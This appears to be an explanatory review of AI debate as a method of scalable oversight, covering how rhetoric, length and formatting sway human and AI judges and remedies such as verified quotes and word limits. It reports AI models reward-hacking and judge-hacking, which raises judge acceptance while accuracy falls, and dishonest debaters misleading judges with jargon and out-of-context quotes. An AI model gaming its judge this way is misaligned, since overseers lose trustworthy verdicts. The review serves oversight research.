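# Removing rhetoric from AI debates: neutral rewriting, restricted argument formats and adjustment for style

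## Why presentation matters when a judge decides between AI debaters

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise an AI system on questions that its supervisor cannot answer unaided. Two AI models argue for opposing answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks a winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) to address a problem in training. Developers commonly train a language model by asking people to compare its answers and rewarding it for the ones they prefer, which stops working once people can no longer tell a good answer from a bad one. Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight. In a debate, a second model helps the supervisor because it is rewarded for finding what is wrong with the first model's answer.

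The judge has only the debaters' words to rely on, and an argument can persuade for reasons that have little to do with whether it is true. Several research groups have therefore tried to make the verdict depend on what the debaters argue rather than how they present it. They have capped the length of arguments, used software to check quotations, rewritten texts in a neutral style, and adjusted scores for length and formatting.

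### The protocol and the argument for it

In the simplest version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads everything and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "choose whoever said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, and training pushes each debater to win as often as it can. After training, the model can give its opening answer without holding a debate.

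Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may not have known any of this. The judge also never hears about the beaches or the average temperature in Alaska, because each debater makes the point most likely to settle the question. A single line of argument, chosen by two strong opponents, represents the whole tree of possible arguments.

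The scheme depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, a debater facing a competent opponent does best by telling the truth, and the hope is that training will converge on both debaters doing so. They say that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

Their theoretical support comes from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. Replace the human judge with a fast algorithm H, one whose running time grows only as a power of the question's size. Working alone, H can answer the problems in the class called P. If one model hands it solutions to check, it reaches the larger class NP. Now let a second model reply. Alice wins a two-move debate on question q if

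∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, if she has some statement x such that H rules for her whatever y Bob answers. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for all" to the formula. When the number of rounds may grow with the size of the question, the judge reaches PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a modest amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time.

For example, suppose Alice and Bob debate how many primes there are below some huge number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which together determine her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice splits that half in the same way, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime.

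Theorists have since found gaps in this account. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the honest side might need exponentially many steps of computation, and presents protocols in which a polynomial number is enough. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that any analysis should put learning at its centre. For rhetoric, though, the important detail is the judge, H. The theorem lets the mathematician choose an algorithm that suits the problem as the judge, and such an algorithm isn't swayed by confident prose. Human and language-model judges can't be tailored to the problem in this way, so they may be swayed by it.

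### How well debate works so far

Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, a baseline that Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. In consultancy, one model argues for one answer without an opponent, and the judge can question the model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes in its summary of the 2023 and 2024 experiments that judges did worse under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. The consultant caused many of the human judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence.

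The most recent large test, from October 2026, is more mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. Participants answered before and after reading, and the researchers arranged for about half of them to start from a mistaken belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = .028) and did not really change with consultancy (51.25% to 48.75%). The debate percentages correspond to 92 readers, 38 of them right beforehand and 53 afterwards, which is a decent-sized effect in a fairly small group.

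Most of the weaker AI judges showed no comparable gain. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro did gain significantly when the researchers prompted the judges to hold particular beliefs beforehand. Carro and colleagues suspect that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and the models probably knew many of these facts from training. Even after its decline, Claude Sonnet 4 was right far more often than the human readers, though its higher accuracy did not come from reading the debates.

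These debaters were given instructions but were not trained on the judges' verdicts, so the study provides little evidence about a debater that has had thousands of attempts to learn what fools a particular judge.

### What a verdict rewards

The 2018 proposal has a section headed "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" Irving and colleagues admitted that such training resembles training for deception. They had considered rewarding both debaters when both were honest, but without a prior definition of honesty, the two could collude on lies that sound consistent. So they kept the debaters as opponents to guard against deception. They also worried about belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. Another worry was that a judge might keep believing an emotionally convincing point after the opponent had shown a different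 point to be misleading.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent Google DeepMind experiment in which one player solved mathematics problems, another criticised the solutions, and a weaker model voted eight times on each exchange. The votes determined the rewards. If six favoured the solver, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25, whether or not the answer was correct. When the researchers trained the solver without a critic, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic with a word limit largely prevented this. But Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict what they can do.

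Judge hacking means winning by exploiting the judge's systematic errors. It is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics against fixed AI judges that did not see the correct answers. For one pairing of model and judge, the judge's acceptance rate on held-out problems rose from 57% to 91% while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 25%. A stronger judge accepted one solution that lays out every step neatly but gives the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

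Judge hacking does not require rhetoric. In the first experiment of Irving and colleagues, the debaters could not write anything and only took turns revealing single pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge model that saw nothing else of the image. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. But the debaters had still found the judge's weak spots by search, since the lies that succeeded clustered on the digits 8 and 9, while the judge's mistakes on randomly chosen pixels were more scattered.

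Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, tried to include such weak spots in the theory. Suppose that human answers are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, and that nobody knows which. Alice argues for a claim and Bob argues against it. Irving would let Bob choose a set of questions, up to that fraction, and overwrite the human's answers to them. In the idealised case where the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice then wins only if her argument holds up no matter which questions, up to that fraction, the human gets wrong.

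The fraction of wrong answers depends on which questions are counted. People may be reliable on the questions they normally meet but mostly wrong on the strange ones that trained debaters steer towards. In the comments, Wei Dai asked how to measure ε on questions with no known answers. Irving suggested buying more accurate human answers where possible, or else raising ε until the system stops making progress and then lowering it a little. He called the second option not amazing. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, observed that some causes of human error produce mostly random mistakes, while manipulation can produce very directed ones.

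Rhetoric looks like a hard case for this approach. A reader who would judge a plain version of an argument correctly may misjudge an ornate one, and the debater chooses which version the reader gets. The debater can therefore cause errors wherever it wants them. The alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists good human input among the assumptions that a debate-based safety argument needs. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues name biased and context-sensitive judgement as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision.

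### Content, presentation and the invariance test

The content of an argument is its claims, its evidence and the inferences that link them. Presentation is everything about how the debater expresses that content: length, formatting, tone, order, emphasis, vocabulary and displayed confidence. Take an invented debate about whether a village well is safe to drink from. One debater writes:

> The well is safe. In March, eleven of twelve samples were below the legal nitrate limit. The twelfth was above it, probably because it had rained heavily the day before.

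Or the same debater writes:

> **The well is unequivocally safe.** Hydrochemical assay of the March sampling series returned **sub-threshold nitrate concentrations in eleven of twelve instances**; the solitary exceedance is self-evidently an artefact of the previous day's high-intensity precipitation.

The opponent gives the same reply to both versions, which is that heavy rain washes fertiliser into wells and it rains heavily in the village most months, so the twelfth sample is the one to worry about. This is a good reply to either version, so a judge who finds it decisive against the plain text but weak against the ornate one is responding to presentation.

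Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, state the test formally. Let x be a text, s(x) the judge's score for it, and T a rewriting that keeps the facts and the logical structure fixed. An unbiased judge satisfies

E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)].

The E stands for the expected score, since an AI judge may answer differently from one run to the next. Any significant gap between the two expected scores measures the bias. In a debate, the score corresponds to the probability that a given side wins, which should not change when T rewrites one side's text and leaves the opponent's alone. With human judges, it evidently can change. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that rhetorical devices moved their verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them.

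A useless judge that gives every text the same score would pass this test, as *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out, so the paper also checks whether a judge marks down texts with hollow or flawed reasoning. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, presents software that runs similar checks. The software paraphrases a response, changes its spacing, and lengthens or shortens it, none of which should change the score. It also rewrites the response so that the correct verdict flips, which should flip the judge's verdict too. None of the four AI judges the paper tested was reliable across all its benchmarks.

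The test also assumes that a suitable T exists, which is open to doubt. Even in the well example, "probably" has become "self-evidently", which a careful reader might call a different claim.

### Where a remedy can act

Designers can intervene at four points between the debater's draft and the final score. They can restrict what debaters write, with a word limit or a rule that every claim must cite evidence. Some systems add verified quotes, which software has matched against the source and marked as genuine. Under such rules, the debater in the well example would have to attach the laboratory's figures and might have to cut "hydrochemical assay" to stay within the word limit.

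They can also let the debaters write freely and change the text before the judge reads it. In style normalization, a trusted paraphraser (a person or model with no stake in who wins) rewrites every argument in one prescribed neutral style. Both versions of the well argument should then look much the same to the judge, and training would be unlikely to favour the ornate one. This works only if the paraphraser leaves the content unchanged.

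Other remedies change the judge. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tries two that need no training. One adds a warning about a specific bias to the judge's instructions, and the other has the judge check its own first verdict for bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compares strategies for reducing bias across five AI judges. Designers can also train a judge to discount rhetoric. In each case, debaters trained against the improved judge can still look for its remaining errors.

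Finally, analysts can correct the scores afterwards. Style control uses many comparisons to estimate how much features such as length and bold type raise a text's chance of winning, then works out how the comparisons would have gone without those differences. It could remove the average advantage of the bold type in the argument about the well, but not the effect of "self-evidently" unless analysts had also measured how confident each text sounds.

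## Which presentation features sway human and AI judges

A word limit acts on length and a paraphraser acts on tone, so choosing between remedies requires knowing which features sway judges. The best evidence on people judging AI debates is the experiment that Liu and colleagues at Brown University published in October 2026, which found the 8.6-point shift mentioned above. Researchers have studied AI judges much more, but mostly by having them score single answers or compare pairs of answers, so it is partly guesswork how far those results apply to debates.

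### Debates over detective stories

Liu and colleagues started from four short mysteries with known solutions, which readers of a puzzle website vote on. For each story, one AI debater accused the real culprit and another accused the innocent suspect whom the website's readers found most suspicious. In "The Diamond Necklace", a necklace vanishes from a bedroom during a dinner party. One side accuses Fiona Duncan, a guest whose pointed heels dent the carpet, and the other accuses Colonel Barrow, whose baggy suit has large pockets. (Fiona did it.)

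Each debate had six turns. Both sides recounted the facts, then made their accusations, then rebutted each other. The researchers generated one plain debate per story. They then regenerated one side's accusation and rebuttal with one of four manipulations, and left the other side's turns as they were:

- Anchoring: the debater leads with one interpretation of the evidence and keeps measuring everything else against it.
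- Fallacies: the debater relies on one of seven standard errors of reasoning, such as a straw man or a false dilemma.
- Jargon: the debater restates ordinary facts in legal or forensic language. In the instructions for this manipulation, a delay becomes a "downstream scheduling variance".
- Verbosity: the debater argues at greater length and adds a second supporting reason.

Each manipulation was applied to the culprit's accuser in some debates and to the innocent suspect's accuser in others, with two versions for each side. This gives 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates. Each of the 369 participants read one debate, without seeing the original story, and picked the side they thought was accusing the real culprit. They earned 50 cents for a correct pick.

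Call the side that speaks first A and the other side B. Let X be +1 when A uses a manipulation, −1 when B does, and 0 in a plain debate. Liu and colleagues fitted the model

P(judge picks A) = σ(α + βX),

where σ converts any number into a probability. The fit gave α = 0.448 and β = 0.366, so A wins 69.3% of the time when A manipulates and 52.0% when B does. Half of that gap is the average shift toward the manipulated side, 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2.

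The separate estimates were 11.1 points for verbosity, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies. None is statistically significant alone, since each manipulation had only 72 to 76 readers. Verbosity came closest, at p = .052 before correcting for the number of tests. The differences between the four estimates are also well within sampling error, so the experiment doesn't show which manipulation works best.

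Participants were correct about 51% of the time in both the plain and the manipulated debates. The average didn't change because the manipulations helped the correct side as often as the incorrect one. But people were close to guessing even in the plain debates, and presentation may have more influence when the arguments themselves don't settle much.

Few readers recognized the manipulation. After giving their verdict, 55% of the readers of manipulated debates said they had noticed biased argument, but so did 49% of the readers of plain ones. Only 30% correctly named the manipulated side, and 11% the type of manipulation. Readers who identified the manipulated side had voted for it less often than the others had (48% against 63%). Noticing the manipulation may have protected them, but the question came after the verdict, so some may simply have called the side they had already rejected the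 biased one. They were also no more accurate than the other readers.

### Problems with the design

The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges toward the manipulated side and moved none away; otherwise they regenerated it. The 8.6-point figure therefore covers only manipulations that had already worked on at least one AI judge, and unscreened rhetoric might have less effect. But training a debater over thousands of rounds would select much more strongly than this screening did, so the figure isn't an upper limit on what training could produce.

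The opponent also never responded to the manipulation, because its turns were the same as in the plain debate. This helps isolate the manipulation's effect, but a real opponent could have said that "downstream scheduling variance" just means the work was late. The experiment leaves out this kind of reply, which debate is supposed to rely on.

In the plain debates, 70.8% of readers picked the side that spoke first. That figure was 66.9% when the first side used a manipulation and 49.7% when the second side did. Compared with the plain debates, then, manipulation seems to have helped only the second speaker. Only 72 people read a plain debate, so this may be chance. The main estimate mostly compares the two manipulated groups with each other.

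Speaking order appeared to matter more than any of the manipulations. Participants were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. Liu and colleagues describe the order as balanced, which is true across the whole set, but it never changed within a story. The culprit's accuser always spoke first in two stories and always second in the other two. If the stories in which the accuser spoke second were harder, that alone would produce the gap.

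Two results suggest that the second pair of stories wasn't harder. On the puzzle website, where people read the whole story, the real culprit received 57% and 35% of the guilty votes in the first pair and 42% and 64% in the second. The six AI judges also did better on the second pair, with 8 correct verdicts out of 12 on the plain debates against 5 out of 12 on the first. So the first speaker probably does have an advantage, but its size will remain unknown until someone runs the same stories in both orders.

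### Which of the four count as presentation

Jargon is the clearest case of presentation, since the debater had to keep the same facts and conclusions and change only the vocabulary. Anchoring is also mostly presentation, since it changes what the debater says first and keeps returning to.

Fallacies are part of an argument's content, not its presentation. A debater who goes from "the witness changed her story after meeting the lawyer" to "the lawyer made her change it" has made a bad inference, and a faithful paraphraser would have to keep it. Verbosity, at least as Liu and colleagues tested it, also involved content, because the longer side gave an extra reason backed by extra facts. A judge who gives that reason some weight isn't making a mistake. This condition, which had the largest estimate, is therefore poor evidence of verbosity bias, which means favouring longer text regardless of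 what the extra words add.

That leaves anchoring and jargon, which had about 150 readers in total. Their estimates average 8.2 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 16 if their errors are independent. People probably do respond to presentation in debates, but the evidence from this experiment is borderline, and it doesn't cover formatting, which none of the debates had.

### Formatting, length and tone with AI judges

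In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) made 200 pairs of answers for each feature by removing it from answers that contained it, then asked AI judges which version was better. A judge indifferent to the feature should prefer the version with it about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo preferred that version 89.5% of the time for bold type, 87% for links and for emojis, 80.5% for exclamation marks and 76% for lists. It preferred an affirmative tone 89% of the time, which is the closest these experiments come to testing displayed confidence.

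Other models had different preferences. Zhang and colleagues also tested reward models, which score answers while another model is being trained. One chose the version with emojis 15% of the time and another 97%. Three of the six preferred answers without the affirmative tone by a wide margin. Very little data can produce such preferences. Adding examples that favoured lists, which made up 0.7% of the training data, raised one reward model's preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. A debater trained against one judge may therefore learn habits that would count against it with another.

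Length and tone can affect an AI judge's score more than errors of fact. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) altered a high-scoring model's answers on a benchmark where an AI judge compares each answer with a fixed rival model's. Making the answers sarcastic lowered the score by 96%, and compressing them as far as possible lowered it by 63%. Changing one important fact in each answer, for instance from "always" to "never", lowered it by only 13%, slightly more than the 8% drop from making the wording bland and repetitive.

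The compression result is hard to interpret, because an answer compressed that much may lose explanations the reader needed, even if every factual claim survives. The comparison between sarcasm and error is more troubling. GPT-4o-mini, the judge in this test, may have missed some of the errors, while the sarcasm was obvious. A debate should help with this weakness, since the opponent has an incentive to point out errors.

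Feuer and colleagues also asked four AI judges to grade answers both overall and on specific criteria, including style and correctness. Across the models they compared, the overall grade had a correlation of 0.999 with the style grade, 0.88 with correctness and 0.11 with conciseness. This doesn't prove that style drove the verdicts, because a judge that rates an answer highly for other reasons may also give it a good grade for style.

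Xu and colleagues ran a broader set of tests, with seven AI judges scoring answers from 1 to 10. For each of seven cues they made a favourable and an unfavourable version of the same answer. These are some of the average changes for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that gave the unedited answers 5.84:

| Cue | Favourable version | Change | Unfavourable version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Slightly padded | +0.16 | Trimmed | −0.60 |
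| Tone | Scholarly vocabulary | +0.17 | Emotional outburst | −0.07 |
| Citations | Invented reference | +0.02 | "Citation needed" tags and a note that no source supports the claims | −0.79 |
| Revision | Note that the answer was carefully revised | +0.77 | Note that nobody reviewed it | −0.57 |
| Approval | Note that most reviewers liked it | −0.46 | Note that few reviewers liked it | −1.56 |

Unfavourable cues generally lowered scores more than favourable ones raised them, and all seven judges showed this pattern. For GPT-4.1, the least affected, unfavourable cues lowered the score by 0.36 on average and favourable ones raised it by 0.02. The second average excludes two favourable cues that lowered the score instead, one of which was reviewers' approval. If the same pattern holds in debates, a debater would gain little by inventing a reference but might gain a good deal by repeating that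 the opponent's claims have no source, whether or not they need one.

Xu and colleagues' results on tone are hard to reconcile with those of Feuer and colleagues, who found that sarcasm drastically lowered an answer's score. Xu and colleagues rewrote an answer about a man lying on moss in a forest so that it ranted about "wretched, damp moss", and edits like this barely changed the score. The most likely explanation is that the tasks differed. Most of Xu and colleagues' questions had a definite answer, which the ranting version still got right, while the benchmark that Feuer and colleagues used has open-ended requests and compares each answer with a rival. Debates are more like that benchmark, because they also have a rival answer and are usually needed for questions where the judge can't check the answer.

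Careless writing can also change AI judges' verdicts, though it has little effect on newer judges. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, added noise (typos, informal spelling and missing punctuation) to 3,822 short texts. Each text discussed two people and a question that invites a stereotype, such as which of two tired workers lacked stamina. An AI judge had to say which person, if either, the text pointed to. With a realistic amount of noise, GPT-5.4 changed about 2% of its verdicts and Llama-3.1-8B between 4% and 12%, depending on the kind of noise.

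Judges switched from "neither" to naming a person much more often than the reverse, by a factor of up to 120. Errors with a consistent direction do not average out over many verdicts, so a trained debater could exploit them. Ryu and colleagues designed their rules to preserve meaning but did not check each altered text, so a few verdicts may have changed because a name was garbled rather than because the judge was inconsistent.

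### Making an edit that changes only the presentation

All of these experiments assume that the edit left the content unchanged. There are roughly three ways to make such an edit. A program can delete a feature or corrupt the spelling by rule. It can also attach a fixed sentence and leave the answer untouched, as Xu and colleagues did for the notes about revision and approval. To change something subtler, such as tone, a language model has to rewrite the text under instructions to preserve the facts, and then somebody should check that the facts are unchanged.

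Xu and colleagues checked whether editing answers for length or tone changed their quality. They gave graduate students 250 pairs of original and edited answers for length and another 250 for tone, and three students rated each pair on factual consistency, logic, completeness and overall quality. A rating of 3 meant that the two versions were equally good. The averages fell between 2.94 and 3.02, well within the 0.30 margin that the researchers had set in advance for equivalence. Still, students judged the edited answer worse in up to 6% of individual ratings, so editing may have damaged some texts despite the averages.

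They then repeated this for four of the other cues, including the citations and the note about reviewers' approval, and the students' ratings again stayed close to 3. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that the AI judges overreact to cues that competent people ignore. But the students saw both versions side by side and could tell that the answer was the same, while the AI judges scored each version alone. People who read only the version marked "citation needed" might also have given it a lower score.

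It is also debatable whether all of these cues are presentation. An invented reference is a false claim about evidence, so it is content, and the remedy is to check the source. A note that most reviewers disliked an answer is information about the answer, though not very good. Of the cues in the table, only length and tone are clearly ones that a paraphraser could remove without deciding what counts as evidence. Those two had modest effects on Llama-3.1-8B, apart from the penalty for trimming.

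### What happens inside an AI judge

With an open model, researchers can examine the computation behind a score as well as the score. As the model reads, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which the next layer uses as input. Xu and colleagues recorded the hidden states of three open models as they read edited and unedited answers. The hidden states for unedited answers formed a tight cluster, and most of those for edited answers fell outside it. In the later layers of Llama-3.1-8B, three to five directions per cue accounted for most of the shift away from the cluster.

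To test whether these directions affect the score, they changed the hidden state h at one layer while the judge was reading, to

h′ = h + αv,

where v is the direction associated with a cue and α sets the strength and sign of the push. Pushing along v made the judge mark down a clean answer as if it carried the unfavourable cue. Pushing the other way on an answer that did carry the cue brought its score back to near the original. A random direction of the same length had less than a tenth of the effect. Borrowing the direction of a different cue gave something in between, so the cues seem to share part of their mechanism but not all of it.

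Xu and colleagues used the same directions to predict when an unfavourable cue would lower an answer's score by at least one point, testing them on three sets of questions left out of the fitting. Given one answer that lost at least a point and one that didn't, the method ranked them correctly 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a language model that saw only the text.

This result is encouraging for detecting when a judge is being swayed, but the evidence is narrow. The models were small, the researchers chose the cues, and they fitted the directions on cases where the score had moved by at least two points. A debater in training would be looking for cues that nobody had listed. Xu and colleagues also present the steering as a way to test causes, not as a finished remedy.

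### Where people and AI judges differ

Only a few studies have tested people and AI judges on the same kind of material. Zhang and colleagues compared about 50,000 choices that people made between chatbot answers with about 170,000 that GPT-4 made on a different benchmark. The answers that people preferred were 20% longer on average than the ones they rejected, and for GPT-4 the difference was 36%. Both favored bold type, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, and GPT-4's preference was usually stronger. GPT-4 also favored emojis and links, but people did not. These are correlations in ordinary answers, and a longer answer with a list may be better. Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment that removed one feature at a time, but it had no human judges.

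Human and AI judges can both rate answers with factual errors above answers that are too short or have bad grammar. Wu and Aji (2025) found this in *Style Over Substance*, where crowd workers, experts and AI models compared answers with deliberate flaws. Grading each quality separately made the AI judges noticeably better at assessing factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve the crowd workers' assessments.

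Liu and colleagues had planned to compare how the manipulations in the detective debates affected people and AI judges, but they dropped the comparison. It would have been biased anyway, because they had selected the debates for their effect on those same AI judges. In the plain debates, which were not selected this way, people picked the first speaker 71% of the time, while the six AI judges did so in 9 of 24 verdicts (38%). With only four plain debates, this is weak evidence that a speaking order chosen to be fair to people might not be fair to an AI judge.

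When an AI judge compares two finished answers, evaluators can cancel out its preference for the answer shown first or second by running the comparison in both orders, as the benchmark used by Feuer and colleagues does. In a debate, the second speaker has read the first speaker's case and may be replying to it, so swapping the order means generating a new debate.

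## Verified quotes and fixed word budgets in reading-comprehension debates

If judges favour longer text and can't tell real references from invented ones, the obvious fixes are to limit length and check references. Researchers tried both in 2023 and 2024, in debates about science-fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. These experiments gave the first clear evidence that debate can help a judge on a realistic task. But the models are long out of date, and later studies suggest that the results depended heavily on the task.

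The stories came from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. The stories are old and obscure, so a judge is unlikely to know the answers already. The researchers chose questions that careful readers answered correctly but most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the text. They also cut each question's four possible answers to two, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one.

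### Human debaters with a limit on quotation

The debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* were people, mostly from New York University's debate team. Each turn could have up to 750 characters, including at most 250 quoted from the story. The software highlighted genuine quotations in yellow. A lone consultant got double both limits, which kept the amount of text per round the same.

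The judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop. A judge who ended with probability p on the correct answer, after choosing to continue t times, scored

S = log₂ p − 0.05t.

A judge who stops immediately with the answers at 50:50 scores −1, while one who continues twice and reaches 90% scores about −0.25. The penalty for continuing kept judges from prolonging a debate until they had read nearly all of the story.

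Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = .04). The average debate revealed only 3.5% of the story.

The researchers then read the roughly 24 debates that judges got wrong and labelled the causes, often more than one per debate. In 46% of them, the honest debater failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in 29%, the dishonest debater appealed to a false intuition. In 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before either side could rebut the other.

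Only 8% of the wrong verdicts (two debates) were attributed to rhetoric and style, and another 13% to the judge relying on superficial features of a debater's behaviour. These labels may understate the effect of presentation, because a missed quotation is much easier to spot in a transcript than the influence of a confident tone. In Liu and colleagues' detective-story experiment, readers were poor at noticing manipulation even when asked about it directly.

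GPT-4 did not do well as a debater. Judges were right 78% of the time in its debates and 80% of the time in its consultancies. It was also unconvincing when it defended wrong answers. In consultancies, judges were more accurate when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). In debates, 35% of the text it quoted had appeared earlier in the same debate, compared with 3% for human debaters.

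### The format that worked with AI debaters

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got much better results from AI debaters. Their debates ran as follows:

1. Each debater receives the story, the question and the answer it must defend. It plans in a private scratchpad and then writes its argument, putting tags around anything it quotes.
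2. A program strips the punctuation and capital letters from the quotation and from the story, then searches the story for the quotation. It marks an exact match as verified and anything else as unverified.
3. Both debaters write at the same time and see each other's argument before the next round. They present their case in round one, attack the opponent's case in round two and answer the attack in round three.
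4. The judge reads the whole transcript and picks an answer, with instructions to trust only verified quotes. A quotation without tags counts as unverified.

Each of the two debaters had at most 150 words per round, including quotations, and a consultant had 300. Over three rounds, the judge read up to 900 words of argument in either format (2 × 3 × 150 or 3 × 300), so debate couldn't outperform consultancy just by supplying more text. Models often missed a word target, so the researchers asked for about 100 words, generated three times as many arguments as they needed, and discarded those with fewer than 70 or more than 150. If too few were left, they truncated one that was too long.

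None of these rules restricted tone. The instructions asked every debater for a "scholarly yet assertive tone", so both sides probably sounded about equally confident.

For the main results, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument. Another copy of the model, which hadn't seen the story, chose the version most likely to persuade a judge. Accuracy was as follows:

| What the judge had | AI judge | Human judges |
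|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

An AI judge that could read the story scored 92.5%. The human figures for debate and consultancy come from 21 people who made 953 judgements on 47 questions. The 60% figure comes from a separate batch of 24 questions, so it is only roughly comparable. Letting human judges question the debaters between rounds made no difference to the judges' accuracy.

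### Why persuasive debaters helped and persuasive consultants did not

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the debaters were. They made 20 debaters from four models by changing how many drafts each one wrote and whether it revised them after criticism. The debaters argued both sides of each question in a tournament and received a rating based on how often they won, which can be calculated without knowing the correct answers. When copies of the same debater then argued against each other on new questions, judges were more accurate if that debater had a high rating. But judges were less accurate with consultants who persuaded them more often.

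The likely reason is that selecting for persuasion helps a bad argument more than a good one. The models' earlier training had encouraged honesty, so they already argued well for correct answers and poorly for incorrect ones. Picking the best of 16 drafts therefore improved the dishonest consultant's arguments most, and there was no opponent to quote the passage that refuted them. In a debate, the honest side also gets 16 drafts, and the story usually contains better evidence for that side.

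The quote tool probably contributed as well. The more persuasive debaters used more and longer verified quotes and invented fewer. The judge was told to discount anything unverified, so persuading it depended partly on skill at finding evidence. If the judge had rewarded polished prose, the same procedure might have selected for that instead.

People may also have responded to different things than the AI judges did. AI judges rated debaters based on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 very differently (79 and −60), but people were almost equally accurate with both.

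### What happened without the restrictions

Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotations contributed by running debates and consultancies in which GPT-4-Turbo could submit only quotations, only arguments, or both. The AI judge did worst with arguments alone, because the dishonest side could make things up. Surprisingly, it did much better with quotations alone than with both, so letting debaters explain their evidence helped the dishonest side more than the honest one. The researchers kept the explanations in their main experiments because people find them more natural to read.

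This striking result favours restricted formats, but it only covers an AI judge and questions that a few lines of a story can often settle. Khan and colleagues examined the human judges' errors in ordinary debates and found that in 26% of them the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14% the story only implied the correct answer. A quotations-only format would presumably do badly on such questions.

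In a test of length, GPT-4-Turbo judged debaters told to write 100, 200 or 300 words, and the longer arguments won more often. Length had already confounded the researchers' earlier experiments, in which debaters who revised their arguments after criticism won more but also wrote more, so it was unclear whether the judge was rewarding the revisions or the length. The final word limits reduced the advantage of writing more but didn't remove it, since one side could still write 150 words against the other's 70.

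One trial with human judges used arguments of 80 to 110 words in some debates and 300 to 350 in others. Across all the trials with GPT-4 debaters, accuracy stayed between 86% and 92% in debates that people read from start to finish without interrupting. This suggests that short arguments did little harm on these questions. It provides little evidence about verbosity bias in people, because both sides of a debate had the same word limits.

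AI judges also tended to favour the answer in one position over the answer in the other. They sometimes reversed a verdict when the answers swapped places, and were more than 98% confident both times. Khan and colleagues therefore had the AI judge read every debate twice, once with the sides swapped. They could do this without generating a new debate because both sides wrote each round simultaneously and never referred to each other by name or position.

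The verification tags had little effect until the AI judge was given stricter instructions about them. To test this, the researchers took finished debates and relabelled one side's verified quotes as unverified. Under the early instructions, the judge was about as accurate as before, so it had been giving both kinds of quote equal weight. Under the stricter instructions, its accuracy was high when they relabelled the quotes of the side defending the wrong answer, and low when they relabelled those of the side defending the right one. The judge was following its instructions, but its decisions depended heavily on the labels, since the quoted words hadn't changed.

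### What a verified quote guarantees

Verifying a quote shows the judge that its words appear in the story in that order, but not who says them, when they are said, whether they are true in the story, or whether they are relevant to the question.

In one debate that Khan and colleagues published, both answers describe a hike taken by a boy called Eddie and his neighbour Teena. In the correct answer, they look for uranium, find nothing and have lunch. In the wrong one, Eddie spends the hike teaching Teena about isotopes. The debater defending the wrong answer quoted Eddie explaining how heat builds up among splitting uranium atoms. Eddie does say this in the story, but at dinner, after the hike.

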